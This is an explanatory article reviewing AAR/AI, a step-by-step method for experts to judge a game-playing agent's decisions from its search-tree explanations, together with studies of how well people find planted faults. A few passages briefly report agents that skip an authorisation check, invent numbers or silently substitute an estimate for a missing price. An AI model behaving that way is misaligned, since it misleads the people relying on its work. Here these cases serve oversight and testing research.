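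The student might next write "kept buying Banelings in the top lane" under "bad" and then see the explanation, a diagram of the agent's four most promising moves and what it predicted would follow from them. The diagram puts the agent's chance of winning at about 16%, so the agent also predicted a loss. Its last purchase may have been the best of several poor options, in which case the mistake came earlier. The student can look through the cards from previous rounds to see when the Banelings stopped being useful.

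At step 6, the student says they would not let the agent make this decision. They would have had it buy Immortals, which are strong against Banelings, as soon as the enemy's wall appeared. For similar decisions, they might let the agent choose units when the enemy has only one type, but not when it has a mixture. One lost game is not enough to establish that condition, but the student can now check it in other games.

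### Other ways of judging an AI system

Most other structured ways to judge technology inform a different decision. Dodge and colleagues mention the 1989 Technology Acceptance Model, which predicts whether a group of people will adopt a system, based largely on how useful and easy to use they think it is. This could help a manufacturer estimate demand for Pat's caregiving system, but it could not help Pat decide when to override the system, because people may be keen to use something that gives bad advice. Dodge and colleagues also point out that published guidelines can help people assess an AI's explanations but don't give them a series of steps to carry out.

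GenderMag, short for Gender Inclusiveness Magnifier, is closer to AAR/AI because it has a fixed series of questions. A product team uses it to find out whether people who solve problems in different ways can use its software. The team chooses an imaginary user, such as "Abi", who avoids risks, has relatively low confidence with computers and likes to gather plenty of information before acting. The team then works through a task one step at a time. For each step, it asks whether Abi would have the right subgoal, whether Abi would take the right action and, after the action, whether Abi would know that it was the right one. Every answer of "no" or "maybe" points to a possible defect in the design, and the team has to explain why it gave that answer.

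In *“Over-the-Hood” AI Inclusivity Bugs*, Anderson, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) studied three teams that used GenderMag on their own AI products. The teams found 83 defects in the information the AI gave its users, and their fixes addressed 47 of them. One product predicted when cold weather would damage grapevines, and its team realised that Abi might not know whether the information was general or specific to Abi's farm. Another team thought Abi wouldn't see the point of studying a graph of soil moisture, so it added a pop-up message showing when and how much to irrigate.

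Both GenderMag and AAR/AI use a repeated set of questions, some asked before an action and some after. In GenderMag, developers imagine how someone else would use the product and list things to fix. In AAR/AI, experts judge the agent's decisions for themselves and form a view on when to rely on it. The grapevine team could make its chart clear without making the forecasts more accurate. A grower who used AAR/AI might discover that the forecasts were poor for one valley but never notice that other growers couldn't read the chart.

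The two methods could also be used together. One of the three teams used GenderMag to examine explanations of a game-playing agent, found that a graph of the agent's scores was hard to interpret, and added a legend. An AAR/AI assessor has to understand this sort of graph at step 5, so a facilitator who fixed it beforehand could spend more of the session on the agent's decisions.

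## What must the expert be shown about the agent's reasoning?

At step 5 of AAR/AI, the assessor compares their own account of a decision with an explanation of how the agent reached it. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI's advice only if it lets them verify that advice. They also think that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Tug of War is a useful case because its agent's plans contain predictions that a player can check within a minute.

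### How the Tug of War agent chooses

Before each round, the agent receives a summary of the game. It covers the round number, the health of each Nexus, the agent's unspent minerals, both players' buildings and pylons, and the number of units of each type in each quarter of each lane. The agent then has to decide what to buy. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, report that it may have anything from tens to tens of thousands of possible purchases, depending on its budget. With the settings they describe, it chooses as follows:

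1. A neural network scores every purchase the agent could make, and the agent keeps the best 20. It does the same from the enemy's side and keeps the best 10.
2. A second network predicts what the game will look like 30 seconds later, when the next round begins, for each of the 200 combinations of the two players' purchases.
3. The agent repeats the first two steps from each predicted state, but keeps only five purchases of its own and three of the enemy's. This gives 3,000 possible states two rounds ahead.
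4. The agent estimates its chance of winning from each of those states.
5. It works backwards from the estimates to a purchase, using a method called minimax.

As Khanna and colleagues explain, the network that ranks purchases in step 1 also makes the estimates in step 4, so the agent has three functions but only two trained networks. The game can end in eight ways, two for each of the four Nexuses, so each estimate consists of eight probabilities that add up to 100%. The agent's chance of winning is the sum of the probabilities of the four endings in which the deciding Nexus belongs to the enemy.

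Minimax picks the purchase with the best worst case. Mai and colleagues' diagram for round 22 listed four enemy replies to the purchase the agent chose, which would leave the agent with a 65%, 53%, 50% or 16% chance of winning. Minimax assumes that the enemy will choose the reply that is worst for the agent, so this purchase counts as 16%. The next three best purchases counted as 11%, 8% and 8%. This method makes the agent cautious because it assumes the enemy can tailor its reply to the agent's purchase, when in the real game the players choose at the same time.

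The Tug of War agent searches through possible moves, as AlphaZero does in chess, Go and shogi. AlphaZero uses the exact rules to work out the result of each move, but the Tug of War agent learned to predict results from records of past games, and its predictions can be wrong or even impossible. Even so, Lam and colleagues thought that after two days of training it was probably better than most people with some experience of the game. An assessor may therefore be unable to name a better move than the agent's.

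### A score or a predicted future

Many agents are *model-free*. They score each possible action and take the one with the highest score, without predicting what will happen next, so their explanations can show only the actions and their scores. A *model-based* agent, such as the one in Tug of War, predicts the results of its actions, and its explanation can include those predictions.

Suppose the system that advises Pat scores "call now" at 0.6 and "wait an hour" at 0.8. Pat may disagree, but nothing that happens in the next hour will show that 0.8 was wrong. If the system also predicts that the grandparent will have eaten by three o'clock without a call, Pat can wait until then and check whether the prediction was right.

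An estimated chance of winning is hard to check for the same reason. An agent that gives itself a 16% chance may win or lose, and neither result shows that the estimate was wrong. A tester could collect several hundred states with similar estimates and count the wins, but an assessor can't do this in one session. A prediction that the enemy will have two more Marines next round is easier to check, because it can turn out to be wrong within 30 seconds.

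Some predictions are plainly wrong. Lam and colleagues describe how five of the agent's own developers and designers spent about four hours looking through search trees from games it had lost. In one predicted state, the enemy had two Immortals but no building that could produce them. Elsewhere, the agent compared two futures in which neither player bought anything for the bottom lane, yet the number of Marines there differed. It also predicted the loss of its own Nexus, which ends the game, but still gave itself a chance of winning in the following round. Because these people had built the agent, their success doesn't show that a domain expert would find the same faults, but any player who knows the rules could understand them.

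Once the developers had described a fault in general terms, they could search for it automatically. They wrote a script to find cases where the agent predicted that Nexus health would rise, which is impossible. In four of the six lost games they searched, the agent had made this error shortly before the end. Some predicted rises were larger than 10%, which could easily mislead the agent in a close game.

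A prediction can fail even when the agent's reasoning is sound, though. The diagram pairs each purchase with the enemy reply that looks worst for the agent, and the enemy may do something else. If the diagram shows Marines and the enemy buys Immortals, the agent may have prepared sensibly for a threat that never came. To test whether the agent understands the effects of moves, an assessor needs its prediction for the purchases both players actually made. Even then, small differences between the prediction and the outcome may be due to chance, because battle damage is partly random.

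### Study One: eleven students thinking aloud

Dodge and colleagues report two small studies of how people use these explanations. In Study One, by Mai and colleagues, 11 students worked through the seven steps and said what they were thinking. They saw the search tree on paper. It showed the agent's four best purchases, the enemy's four best replies to the first of these, the state that the agent predicted would follow, and the same again for the next round.

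The researchers classified the students' remarks with Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to divide learning into six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Recalling that Banelings are good against Marines counted as remembering. Judging a decision and giving reasons counted as evaluating, and proposing something new, such as saving a few minerals every round, counted as creating. All 11 students reached the evaluating level at least once, and 10 reached the creating level.

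This result is less impressive than it sounds, because AAR/AI asks whether the assessor would let the agent make each decision, and a student who answered and gave a reason would reach the fifth level almost automatically. The ratings also don't show whether the judgements were right, so a well-argued mistake could count as evaluation. Study One had no group without the questions, so it doesn't show how many students would have reached these levels anyway.

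The questions affected what people talked about. Dodge and colleagues sorted 750 remarks by the kind of information in them, and the mix differed from question to question. For example, when students were asked what they would change about the agent's decisions, about half of their remarks were about how to get a different result. The researchers see this variety as a strength of AAR/AI but acknowledge that the wording of the questions may explain some of it.

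Many students said the steps kept their thinking organised or logical. One student found no benefit, believing that their experience with strategy games had already made the agent's behaviour clear. Each student went through the same questions eight times, and some complained of repetition.

Two students had a more serious complaint, which was that they could not tell where the chances of winning came from. One student with less experience of strategy games accepted the higher scores as enough reason for the agent's choice, whereas two with more experience disputed them. Dodge and colleagues compare the estimates at the end of the tree to axioms, and the choice of purchase to a theorem. The choice follows from the estimates, but the tree gives no reason to believe the estimates. A student could check every step of the minimax calculation and still accept a bad purchase because one estimate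 was wrong.

### Study Two: scores against predicted futures

For Study Two, the researchers recruited 22 students and randomly assigned 11 to each kind of explanation. Both groups watched the same agent make the same decisions. For the model-free group, the software hid the predicted futures but still showed the purchases and their scores. The students assessed seven decisions from a game that the agent won in round 37. They had four minutes to write a prediction for each decision, two to study the explanation and four to answer the questions.

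The researchers then counted "explanation-informed statements", remarks about the agent's reasoning that clearly drew on the explanation and not just on the game or guesswork. The last row of the table comes from Dodge, Anderson and colleagues.

| | Model-free (scores only) | Model-based (scores and predicted futures) |
|---|---|---|
| Observations about the explanation | 7 | 23 |
| Inferences about how the agent works | 9 | 16 |
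| Bug reports | 4 | 9 |
| All explanation-informed statements | 20 | 48 |
| Students who made at least one | 5 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

The model-based explanations contained much more to comment on, so a higher count is not surprising. Bug reports made up about a fifth of the statements in both groups, and their content is more informative than their number.

All four reports from the model-free group were disagreements with the agent's strategy. In one, a student asked why it did not commit to destroying a weak Nexus. The other three were objections to its leaving minerals unspent in round 36. The agent won in the next round, so saving the minerals seems to have done it no harm. Settling such a disagreement would require showing that a different purchase would have worked better, which is difficult for an assessor who may play worse than the agent.

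Students in the model-based group could also point to predictions that had failed, which Dodge and colleagues call falsification, after the philosopher Karl Popper. One wrote that the agent had strengthened the bottom lane against an attack that then came in the top lane. Another noticed that the prediction of Marines was wrong because only two Immortals had appeared. Anyone with the replay and the diagram can check these statements without being good at the game.

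Predictions that turn out wrong can also suggest when to be careful. One student noticed that the agent kept preparing for an attack on the bottom lane and neglecting its defence of the top lane. If that pattern held in other games, an assessor might check the agent's purchases whenever the top lane was under threat.

However, several of these reports were about what the enemy would do, and they may show only that the enemy did not make the move minimax assumed. The researchers also counted a remark as a bug report if the student only found the explanation confusing. The eight examples they quote from the model-based group came from four students, so a few observant people may account for much of the difference.

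### The first view matters most

Study Two's software let students add more purchases to the tree, and the model-based group could also open up the predicted future for any of them. Of the 21 students with usable screen recordings, ten, five in each group, only panned and zoomed, so they saw only the default view. For the model-based group, that view showed the agent's five best purchases but a full predicted future for only the best one.

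Students who explored further usually worked down from the top. They opened another future 50 times, and 31 of those times it belonged to the second- or third-best purchase. Four students opened futures until they filled the screen, then scanned up and down. Dodge and colleagues concluded that the software should have filled the screen from the start.

The default view was enough for some people, though. Two of the three students whose refuted predictions the researchers quote never went beyond panning and zooming, so persistent exploration did not set these three apart. With so few people this could be chance, but it suggests that designers should put a checkable prediction on the first screen before they add more controls.

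A fuller display also has drawbacks. Some students couldn't remember which shape stood for which unit, and one found the boxes too far apart to compare quickly. Fifteen students also filled in a standard workload questionnaire. The model-based group reported less mental demand than the model-free group (a median of 11 against 14.5) and less effort (13 against 15.5), but more frustration (9 against 3). Perhaps seeing the predicted futures saved them from imagining what would happen, while the diagram was annoying to read, but fifteen students are too few to tell.

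### Which alternatives to include

In Study One, seven students were happy with the size of the tree, three wanted a larger one and one wanted a smaller one. One student asked for every possible action and outcome, which could mean showing tens of thousands of purchases before any of the enemy's replies. For Study Two, the researchers raised the number of purchases from four to five. To keep the tree readable, they also cut the enemy's replies from four to one, so the tree was less likely to include the reply the enemy actually made.

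An expert who sees only the agent's favourites can't compare them with the options it rejected. One student in Study One doubted that the four purchases on the diagram were the best four, and another wanted to see the worst option as well as the best. If the expert thinks a rejected option is good but the agent gives it a very low chance of winning, the expert can look at the predicted future to see what the agent predicts would go wrong. Khanna and colleagues later used a display that showed the top two, the middle one and the bottom two of the agent's 20 shortlisted purchases.

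But even the bottom two had made the shortlist. If the ranking network wrongly rejects an excellent purchase at the first step, the agent never predicts its consequences, and the purchase appears nowhere in the tree. An assessor can discover this kind of error only by asking about an option that the agent did not put forward. Several students in Study Two wanted to do something similar, because they could not understand why the agent had not spent all its minerals and suspected that it had not properly considered doing so. The agent does score such purchases, but it has no category for "spend everything". Dodge and colleagues suggest a search tool that would find every action of a kind the user cares about, which would let Pat ask about all the options that involve a neighbour.

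The right selection also depends on what the person is doing. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) describes a system that uses an AI agent's scores to choose a set of actions for a person to pick from. Leaving out the options that the agent rates poorly may help someone who has to act, but it would hide the ratings that someone assessing the agent needs to check.

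### Tracing a number to its source

The trees in Study One highlighted the path behind the agent's choice, so a student could trace the 16% in round 22 to the state two rounds later that it came from. Study Two's display added bars that divided the chance of winning among the ways the game could end. Unlike a single percentage, these bars let two students see that the agent still predicted a win by destroying the enemy's top Nexus, which they thought was a mistake.

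But another student in the model-based group asked where the percentage came from. A neural network produced it, with no intermediate steps that a player could inspect. Dodge and colleagues suggest that people may need to be able to trace such numbers before others can hold them accountable for relying on an agent. A developer could at least report how often the agent had won from states with similar estimates. This would help an assessor decide how much weight to give the number, though it would not explain how the network arrived at it.

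Tracing works as well as it does here because the agent plans with information that players can read, such as units, buildings and health. Lam and colleagues warn that tracing will be harder for agents that use learned internal codes with no obvious meaning. Model-free agents have no predicted futures to display. Some researchers generate a plausible rationale for these agents' choices afterwards, but it may not match how the agent chose, and the same is true of a rationale written by a language model. The search tree, by contrast, records the calculation itself, even if the assessor sees only part of it.

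### Whether people understood the agent correctly

Neither study measured whether the students understood the agent accurately. Dodge and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the groups in Study Two were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison. Fewer than half of the students in Study One had played strategy games for at least ten hours, so many were hardly domain experts. The counts are also a little uncertain, because the paper reports that 50 written responses drew on the explanations but its table contains 68 statements, and it does not explain the difference.

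One way to measure accuracy is to ask people to predict what the agent will do. In an experiment in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants predicted an agent's next action, read an explanation and then predicted again. They were significantly more accurate with explanations from the paper's new method than with none. AAR/AI assessors already make such predictions, so a facilitator could score them with little extra work, though the scores would not measure an assessor's ability to tell a good action from a bad one.

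Another way is to give people a failure with a known cause. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot failing to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Participants had to choose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. Everyone saw four snapshots of the robot's run. One group also saw a picture beside each snapshot, showing what the surroundings should have looked like for the robot to take the right action. To produce these pictures, the researchers trained a network to work backwards from a desired result to the state that would have come before it.

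The group with the extra pictures understood the robot's behaviour significantly better. Such explanations could be very useful to an expert because they point to a condition for relying on the agent, such as whether a particular object is in its usual place. But Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained the robot in layouts that never changed, which made it unusually sensitive to a missing or misplaced object. They also invented recipes with ingredients such as lava so participants could not rely on common sense. The experiment therefore measured how much the pictures helped people with no relevant knowledge, whereas a domain expert would already know a good deal.

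## Does following the steps help people find more faults?

All participants in the two small studies of AAR/AI used its questions, so the studies could not show whether the steps help. Khanna and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment in which some players of strategy games used AAR/AI and others examined the same agent without it. The agent's explanations contained ten known faults. Players with AAR/AI earned nearly three times as much credit for finding them as players without it, but still less than a quarter of the credit available.

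### Two groups with the same explanations

The researchers recruited 65 people who had played strategy games for at least ten hours and had never taken a class in AI or machine learning. They assigned 33 to the AAR/AI group and 32 to the comparison group by coin flip. About two-thirds of the participants were students, and the median age was 24. Participants took part by video call in two-hour sessions.

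For the first 30 to 40 minutes, a researcher taught everyone the rules of Tug of War and how to read the agent's explanations. The researcher also told them that the Friendly AI would lose and that their task was to find "problems" in its actions. The researcher did not define "problem" and would not say whether something counted as one if they asked.

The replay of the game stopped at two decision points, in rounds 8 and 15. Each time, players predicted what the agent would buy, watched the round and described what the agent had done. They saw the explanation only after that. It was a search tree with a row for each of five purchases, and players clicked on the parts that looked wrong and wrote about them. They had to spend between 10 and 40 minutes on each decision.

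The groups differed in three ways:

| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| After watching the round | Said what the agent had done, why, and what they would change | Said what the agent had done |
| For each problem in the explanation | Answered questions about what was wrong, why, and what they would change, and could add a label | Wrote a description |
| Order of work | Finished one row before starting another, and could not change it afterwards | Moved freely among the rows |

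### Ten faults with known answers

There is usually no answer key, so the researchers chose faults that broke the rules of the game or contradicted the agent's other predictions. They used scripts to search the agent's reasoning for such errors and checked the results by hand. They then picked five faults for each decision and exaggerated nine of the ten, because people in a pilot study had rarely noticed the subtler ones.

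Half of the faults were in the states the agent predicted. In one, the enemy had a single building for Immortals, which could have produced only one Immortal by the next round, but the agent predicted two.

The other half were in the agent's estimates of its chance of winning. In one, the agent compared two purchases that differed by a single Marine building, and gave itself more than a 99% chance of winning with one and 0.1% with the other. One building could not turn a near-certain win into a near-certain loss, so a player could infer that the agent had flipped the probabilities.

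Players could earn two points for each fault, one for marking the right place and one for describing the fault fully. A partly correct description earned half a point. Recall was a player's total divided by the 20 points available. Precision was the same total divided by twice the number of reports the player made, since each report could earn two points.

Suppose a player makes eight reports. One locates and fully describes a fault, another locates a second fault but only partly describes it, and the other six score no points. The player has 3.5 points, so recall is 17.5% and precision is about 22%. If the player then reports the first fault three more times, recall stays the same but precision falls to about 16%, because repeated reports add no points.

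### What the players found

| Average per player | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problem reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall, all faults | 0.233 | 0.080 |
| Recall, predicted states | 0.258 | 0.086 |
| Recall, chances of winning | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Precision, all faults | 0.179 | 0.116 |

The difference in recall was large (d = 1.12) and statistically significant (p < 0.0001). It was also significant for each type of fault. The paper's list seems to have swapped the types of two faults, which may have affected the results by type but not the overall result. More players found each of the ten faults with AAR/AI than without it.

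The evidence on precision is weaker. The difference was moderate (d = 0.51) and only just significant (p = 0.046), and it was not significant for either type of fault alone. Still, it is some evidence that players did not raise their recall by reporting almost everything as a problem, since that would probably have lowered their precision.

Anyone reading the reports would have more to get through from players with AAR/AI. On average, these players earned credit for the equivalent of 2.3 fully described faults from 13.2 reports, so about 11 reports' worth of material earned nothing. Players without AAR/AI averaged the equivalent of 0.8 faults from 6.3 reports, leaving about 5.5 reports' worth that earned nothing.

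Some of that material may have been correct. Players got credit only for the ten listed faults, so a sensible objection to the agent's strategy earned no credit. The AAR/AI group also used labels such as "no problem" 70 times, about once for every six reports, to record that something was fine after all. Khanna and colleagues do not say whether they left these reports out of their counts. If the counts include them, players with AAR/AI reported fewer real concerns than the total suggests, and their precision was higher than 0.179.

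The row-by-row format may have encouraged such entries. There were ten rows across the two decisions, and the AAR/AI player with the fewest reports made nine. Three-quarters of the comparison group made fewer than nine.

Players who used AAR/AI differed more from one another in the number of faults they found than players who did not. The standard deviation of recall was 0.160 with AAR/AI and 0.105 without it, or about 1.6 and 1.1 faults. Relative to the average, however, the spread was smaller with AAR/AI. Oregon State University's December 2021 article *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* is therefore only partly right that people who used AAR/AI found far more bugs "with greater consistency". Consistency matters because one argument for fixed steps was that they would stop careful people from reaching very different judgements of the same agent.

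### "Almost six times as likely"

Players with AAR/AI had, on average, 5.9 times the odds of finding any particular fault, where the odds are the number of people who find it divided by the number who miss it. Khanna and colleagues write that these players were almost six times as likely to find it, which overstates the result because odds are not probabilities.

Suppose 40% of one group and 10% of another find a fault. The first group is four times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is six, because the first group's odds are 40 to 60 (0.67) and the second group's are 10 to 90 (0.11).

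Odds ratios can also change sharply when few people succeed. If 6 of the 33 players with AAR/AI and 1 of the 32 without it found a fault, the odds ratio would be 6.9. If one more player without AAR/AI found it, the ratio would drop to 3.3. The researchers could not calculate an odds ratio for one of the ten faults because nobody without AAR/AI found it.

Average recall is a better measure of the benefit. It was about 2.9 times as high with AAR/AI as without it, which is still a large improvement for people with no training in AI.

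### A bundle of changes

The experiment does not show which part of AAR/AI helped. The AAR/AI group answered extra questions, could label problems, and had to work through the tree one row at a time. Any of these could have produced the improvement.

For example, the fixed order alone might explain much of the difference. A player who explores the tree freely may study the agent's favourite purchase and never look closely at the fourth or fifth row. Having to finish each row makes players look at more of the tree, and several of the faults were easy to recognise once someone looked in the right place. If the order is what helps, telling players to check every row might work nearly as well as the full procedure.

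The AAR/AI group also spent significantly more time on both decisions. They probably used some of the extra time to answer the additional questions, but they may have used some of it to look for faults. Khanna and colleagues don't report a comparison that adjusts for the difference in time. Requiring both groups to spend the same time on each row could help separate the effect of the steps from the effect of the extra time.

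The scoring may also have favoured the AAR/AI group. Its players answered several questions about each problem, so they had more chances to earn points for description. The extra answers would have made it hard to hide a player's group from the people who marked the reports, and the paper does not mention any attempt to do so. Two researchers independently marked a fifth of the data, and their agreement was about 81%.

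The experiment may understate the benefit of the full procedure, because the comparison group also followed a good part of it. Both groups had the tutorial, which covers steps 1 and 2 of AAR/AI. Both also predicted the agent's next purchase, as in step 3, and said what it had done, as in step 4. People given no procedure at all might have done worse than the comparison group.

### Labels and the search for patterns

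The labels were new to AAR/AI. The researchers hoped that naming problems would help players see what several had in common. A player who calls an error "Nexus health" might then check the health of every Nexus in the tree, whereas a label like "problem2" gives no clue about where to look next.

Players could write whatever they liked, and one label was simply "bored". Khanna and colleagues sorted the labels into eight kinds and compared them with the players' scores. Three kinds went with higher scores:

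| Kind of label | Example | Correlation with score (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas about AI or its explanations | "overestimation of ability" | 0.535 |
| Counting and arithmetic | "battlefield counting issues" | 0.504 |
| Ideas from the game | "unit disappear" | 0.455 |

The other kinds, such as labels that only numbered the problems or gave their position on the screen, had small negative correlations with the score.

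The successful labels suggest how people found the faults. Some players seem to have gone through the tree branch by branch, following the agent's reasoning. Others checked its sums, like the player who noticed that the display showed six Marines when there should have been nine. A third approach was to look for events that made no sense in the game, such as a badly damaged Nexus suddenly returning to full health. Only this last approach clearly depends on knowing the game well.

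These are correlations among 33 people at most, so they don't show that labelling improved anyone's score. A player who already understands a fault can easily give it a meaningful name, while a confused player may have nothing better to write than "error". Judging by the chart's caption, the researchers also seem to have compared the points earned under each kind of label with the player's total. If so, some of the correlation is automatic, because the total includes those points. A fairer test would give two groups the AAR/AI questions and let only one write labels.

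### Exaggerated faults and a losing agent

Some of the exaggerations were large. The agent had four buildings for Marines in one lane, and the researchers changed its prediction to 21 Marines there. In another predicted future, they set a Nexus's health to 20 in one round and 100 in the next. A player who looked at these numbers had a good chance of noticing that something was wrong.

Naturally occurring errors can be much less obvious. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer for them. In six cases the agent could not find the youth price it needed and used an estimate instead. Only three people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct price.

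Khanna and colleagues reply that the exaggeration does not make the comparison unfair, because both groups saw the same exaggerated faults. They also found no sign that the size of the exaggeration affected the results. The reply is sound, but the benefit of AAR/AI might still be different for natural faults. A better search might help a great deal with faults that are barely visible to a careful reader, but it won't help with faults too subtle for anyone to see.

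The one fault that the researchers left unchanged was of the second kind. The agent predicted three futures that should have been identical in that lane, but one of them had one Marine fewer. At least one player with AAR/AI found this fault, and nobody without it did. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one fault.

The players also knew more than a real assessor would. They knew that the agent was going to lose, so they could assume it had made mistakes. The researchers had also cut the tree down to a part that contained evidence of every fault. A test pilot assessing a new aeroplane does not know whether it has any faults, and may have to search through far more material.

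The precision figures may not carry over to an agent with fewer faults. Each of the two decisions contained five faults, yet most of what players reported earned no credit. If the agent had been free of faults, every problem they reported would have been a false alarm. The experiment did not include such an agent, so it cannot show whether AAR/AI makes people more likely to find fault with good decisions. If it does, Pat could end up overriding sound advice about a grandparent.

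Even with these advantages, players with AAR/AI missed most of the faults. Khanna and colleagues think the two-hour session was probably too short to complete the task, and again point out that both groups had the same limit. People might find more faults with more time, but a busy expert might not have more than two hours either. A short list of faults from such a session would not show that the rest of the agent's reasoning was sound.

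### Time and effort

The researchers expected AAR/AI to be more tiring, because the most effective explanations in their earlier work had demanded more mental effort. But when players filled in a standard workload questionnaire at the end, the groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any of its five scales, including time pressure, even though the AAR/AI group had spent longer on the task.

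The extra steps may still add to the workload. Fourteen of the 65 players did not complete the questionnaire, 8 with AAR/AI and 6 without. If they were the most tired or fed up, the results would make the task look easier than it was. With only 51 responses, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. Khanna and colleagues say that further studies need to settle whether AAR/AI adds to the workload and, if so, whether the effort goes into better scrutiny or is wasted.

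### Planting faults to test a procedure

To test AAR/AI in another field, researchers would again need faults with known answers. They could find natural ones, as Khanna and colleagues did, or create them by damaging a working agent. Dodge (2022) calls these damaged agents "mutant agents" in *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI*. The idea comes from mutation testing, which software engineers have used since the 1970s. They make a small change to a program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and check whether any of their tests fail. If none do, the tests need improvement.

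Dodge trained a neural network to play a version of noughts and crosses in which players try to get four in a row on a nine-by-four board. To make a mutant, Dodge copied the network and added random numbers to the weights in one layer, which are values the network learned in training. Larger random numbers generally did more damage. Dodge chose five mutants and the original, and had each pair play 1,000 games to establish their true order. The best agent won 4,470 of its 5,000 games and the worst won 503.

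Ten people then watched six of these agents play and tried to rank them, using a version of AAR/AI that asked about whole games instead of single decisions. Two got the order exactly right. On average, people put 2.9 agents in the correct place, compared with one for random guessing. Seven people correctly placed the best agent and seven the worst, but only three the third-best. Everyone used AAR/AI, so the results don't show whether it helped.

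Dodge later used the same method to compare explanations. Eight groups, 87 people in total, ranked four agents, each group using a different combination of three charts or no chart. The group with no charts disliked having no explanations, but it made the third-smallest errors and did better than the group with all three charts. Without a known order to compare the rankings with, the researchers might have relied on people's opinions and missed this.

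A ranking shows whether people can tell a better agent from a worse one, but not whether they can find out what is wrong with an agent, which AAR/AI requires them to do. Random damage to a network may not even produce a fault that a person could describe, and Dodge acknowledges that such damage may not resemble the systematic errors of real AI systems.

Other kinds of damage have a clear cause. Dodge altered one copy of an agent so that it always registered a particular square as the opponent's. That copy won 291 of 600 games against a fixed set of opponents, while the original won 289. Another copy never played on a particular square, and it won only 55. Dodge rated this approach poorly because its effect on an agent's quality was hard to predict. But the approach seems well suited to testing AAR/AI, because an assessor could say exactly what was wrong. The first copy would be an especially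 good test because it had a definite fault that did not show up in its results.

To test AAR/AI on a refund agent, for example, researchers could make one copy that leaves import duty out of refunds and another that ignores the age of an order. They could then give the agents to refund specialists, randomly assigning half to use AAR/AI and half to examine the agents in their own way for the same amount of time. Some specialists in each group should get the unaltered agent, so that the researchers can also count false alarms.

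Software developers already plant faults in agents built on language models to find out how good their automated tests are. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes ways to alter an agent's instructions, tools, underlying model or context, one at a time. The planted faults in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) include a customer-support agent that skips an authorisation check and a data-analysis agent that invents numbers. TDAD's score excludes any altered agent that does not show the planted behaviour in several attempts. A test of human assessors would need a similar rule, because assessors cannot find a fault that does not show in the decisions they review.

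### No independent replication

No other team appears to have published a replication of the experiment by Khanna and colleagues, or a later controlled comparison of people with and without AAR/AI. At the end of 2021, the original team was looking for partners to validate the method further, according to Oregon State University. The evidence that AAR/AI helps people find faults therefore comes from one experiment, run by the team that developed the method, with one agent and two decisions in a single game.

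Some recent experiments have a similar design but vary the evidence or tools people have rather than the steps they follow. In *Self-Regression-Test* (2026), 18 graduate students in software engineering made 1,080 judgements about whether an update had preserved an agent's behaviour. They saw the changes to the agent alone, the changes with records of three runs, or the changes with the results of automated tests. With the test results, they were less likely to accept a bad update and less likely to reject a good one. Evidence like the second finding is still missing for AAR/AI.

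*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes an experiment in which machine-learning researchers look for errors in a paper that an AI agent wrote. The experimenters used language models to propose 75 errors to plant, then removed duplicates and any that would be almost impossible to find in the time allowed. Every participant gets the same paper and code. One group may search the code but not use AI tools, while another can question an AI agent designed to audit the work. The experiment could also test a procedure if it added a group that followed a fixed series of steps without the audit agent.

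## Which decisions should be reviewed, and how many?

Reviewing a single decision took as long as five to seven minutes in the first study of AAR/AI, and between 10 and 40 minutes in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues. Agents built on language models are no quicker to check. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), people checking the records of industrial agents for invented information spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each run. Even at six minutes per decision, a specialist would need 100 hours to review 1,000 refunds. Experts can therefore examine only a small part of what an agent does, and what they find depends heavily on which part they choose.

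The AAR/AI researchers have chosen decisions in several ways. For their first study, they timed some pilot participants and found that a two-hour session was too short for all 22 decisions in the game, so they had students analyse every third decision and the last one, eight in all. Regular spacing shows how a game develops, and nobody has to know beforehand where the problems are. But assessors can spend as much time on routine purchases as on decisive ones.

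For the second study, Dodge and colleagues picked seven decisions that had a sizeable effect on the outcome. Choosing decisions this way requires knowing how the game ended. It also leaves out faults that happened to do no harm, such as a wrong prediction when the agent was winning easily, even though the same fault could do harm in another game.

Khanna and colleagues used two decisions they knew contained faults. That suits an experiment, but an assessor who already had a list of faults would have much less reason to search.

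### From a lost game to one decision

Outside an experiment, assessors usually have to find the important decisions themselves. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues (2021), in *Why did my AI Agent Lose?*, extended AAR/AI to help them do so. Their version has three levels:

1. **The whole episode.** The assessor studies charts of the game from start to finish and notes which decisions deserve a closer look. The charts show the health of each Nexus, the forces in each lane and the chances of winning that the agent gave its possible purchases.
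2. **A single decision.** The assessor predicts and describes the agent's decision, as in the original steps. A small panel compares the agent's prediction with the actual result, so an assessor in a hurry can skip the replay.
3. **The explanation.** The assessor explores the agent's search tree. Most purchases start as a single line with a chance of winning, and the assessor can expand any of them to see the predicted states.

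Tabatabai and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined user called Jane, who knows StarCraft II and wants to know why the Friendly AI lost a game of Tug of War. The health chart shows the AI's bottom Nexus failing from round 13. The enemy's forces in that lane began to pull ahead at about round 11, so Jane looks at that round first. She finds that the enemy bought nine Marines for the bottom lane, whereas the agent had predicted a single Immortal.

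Jane expects the agent to respond in the bottom lane in round 12, but it builds in the top lane. The explanation shows that the agent gave most of its options, in both lanes, a 98% or 99% chance of winning. Jane concludes that the agent underestimated the threat. She suggests training it on more games in which it is strong in one lane and slightly behind in the other.

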